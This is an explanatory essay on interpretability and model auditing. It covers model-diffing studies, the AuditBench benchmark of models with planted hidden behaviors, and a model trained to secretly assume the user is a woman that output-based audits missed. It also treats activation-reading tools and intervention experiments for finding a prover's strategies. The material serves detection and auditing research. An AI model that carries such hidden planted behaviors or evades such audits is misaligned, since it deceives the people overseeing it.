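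### A behavior that the outputs rarely showed

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also compares two methods, but both use only the models' outputs. One method asks a language model to list differences between two models' responses, then groups and summarizes them. The other uses a sparse autoencoder from a separate "reader" model, which processes the text that the two models wrote. The autoencoder's features therefore describe that text, not the computation that produced it.

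The researchers collected responses to 1,000 prompts from real users and tested the proposed differences on another 500. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the autoencoder's descriptions tended to be more literal. In one comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's description was that the newer version "uses tables", while the autoencoder's was that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The first kind of description is more useful for finding strategies in proofs.

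Both methods failed on a model that its developers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers, but not the assumption itself. The model showed the assumption when asked a suitable question, such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. When the researchers collected 200 more responses to each of those 57 prompts, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, which was not significantly different from the original model.

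Better analysis of the same responses would therefore have helped little. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. Better-chosen prompts might also have revealed it. A published corpus of proofs has the same limitation, because a method that its problems rarely call for will rarely appear in it, whichever technique someone uses to analyze the proofs.

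### Predicting what a change will do

The behaviors in AuditBench are artificial. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviors that nobody had planted. In one case, a Google model misread a short function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names `max` and `min` evidently caused this mistake, because it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers replaced them with `a` and `b`.

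Their automated system carried out thousands of investigations like this. They then showed another AI agent the original exchange and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. In some runs, the agent could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three had helped in earlier experiments with planted behaviors.

None of the tools helped the agent tell true claims from false ones here. Across settings, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their reports usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. One tool's reports stated this explicitly for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered.

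Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to read from activations than natural ones because narrow training leaves a concept active even when nothing in the prompt relates to it. An investigator can therefore look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior, on their account, is usually in the prompt, where anyone can already see it.

The experiment allowed the agent only to read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the test itself. The result is therefore evidence against relying on readings alone, not against weight-based methods in general. Still, for simple behaviors like this one, it is hard to do better than editing the prompt. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

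### What is missing for problem-solving strategies

These experiments study tendencies, such as flattery or a misleading association, not methods for solving problems. An agent succeeds in AuditBench by describing a behavior in a sentence or two, but a description of a proof strategy should also help somebody prove a held-out theorem. AuditBench has a known right answer for each model, while nobody has a list of the strategies a frontier prover uses.

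AuditBench's best tools also work by sending the model new prompts. Someone who has only OpenAI's October manuscripts can't do that, so the high scores of output-based tools are weak evidence of how much can be learned from a fixed corpus.

The closest result on procedures comes from MIPS, the system that turns small trained networks into Python code. Michaud and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Of the 62 tasks, MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4 solved 30. Both solved 19 of the same tasks, so together they solved 43. But the comparison counted programs that perform the task, and GPT-4 wrote its own solutions, so its programs aren't evidence of how the trained networks worked.

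Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) study strategies more directly in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*. They built six families of tasks, including sorting lists and solving linear equations, in which a program can recognize which of several known strategies a written solution follows. They found that a language model's activations already contained information about the strategy.

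They then retrained the model with an additional input that works like a dial, using only the model's own solutions and no strategy labels. Training concentrated on the points where the original model's predictions of what to write next were uncertain, because those points often determine which approach a solution takes. The dial's settings came to correspond to strategies, and the same setting could produce the same strategy on different problems.

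This approach uses both kinds of access, since it learns from a corpus of solutions and starts from the model's weights, but the experiment doesn't measure which contributes more. A program can also recognize the strategies in the written solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model works the way its solution suggests.

Researchers could compare the two methods directly on networks whose procedures they already understand, such as the Clock and Pizza networks for adding on a 59-hour clock. With equal budgets, one team could query the networks and another could inspect their weights. Each team would then predict which sums a network gets wrong after part of it is damaged. Both teams could also try to find a method that solves new problems, because the team that explains a network better may not be better at finding reusable mathematics.

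### Using outputs to find a hypothesis and weights to test it

The two approaches are most useful together. A pattern in the outputs suggests what a network might be doing, and an intervention can then test whether the network does it.

Charton's greatest common divisor network is a good example. Its answers in base 10 followed a rule that accounts for factors of 2 and 5 but ignores 3. This suggests that the network records divisibility by 5 somewhere in its activations, separately from divisibility by 2. A researcher could test the idea as follows:

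1. Give the network 20 and 30. The correct answer is 10, and the rule also gives 10.
2. Give it 12 and 14, for which the answer is 2, and save the activations that seem to record divisibility by 5.
3. Run the first pair again, but replace those activations with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 10 to 2.
4. Repeat the experiment with other activations chosen at random. If the answer changes just as often, the result means little.

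The weights could also help decide between the two programs that fit the outputs of Charton's model. One computes the greatest common divisor and then removes factors such as 3, and the other only looks at the last digits. For 60 and 90, the greatest common divisor is 30, but both programs answer 10. If a thorough search found no activations that distinguish such pairs from pairs whose greatest common divisor is 10, that would be strong evidence against the first program.

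Researchers disagree about whether thinking of possible explanations is the harder half of this work. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had good evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that possible explanations are easy to think of. They took four published cases in which a tool that reads activations had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In every case, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

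The results probably differ because AuditBench's agent has to find an unknown behavior, whereas the models in the other experiment had a specific one to explain. Someone who has found a recurring lemma in a corpus also has something specific to explain, so access to the weights is likely to be more useful for testing ideas than for suggesting them. Karvonen and colleagues likewise recommend treating causal claims from activation-reading tools as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

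For a theorem prover, the strategy to disable could be the use of a mined lemma. The researcher would suppress activations that differ between problems that seem to need the lemma and equally hard problems that don't, then check whether the prover fails mainly on the first group. The two groups need to be similar in length, subject and wording. Otherwise, the activations may reflect those differences instead of the use of the lemma, a problem like the one with the probe that recognized test sets.

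A positive result would be good evidence that the prover relies on something like the lemma, but a negative result would be harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that intervening on a correctly identified mechanism can fail to control the behavior, partly because other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled one. The prover might therefore keep finding the same proofs even if it normally uses the lemma.
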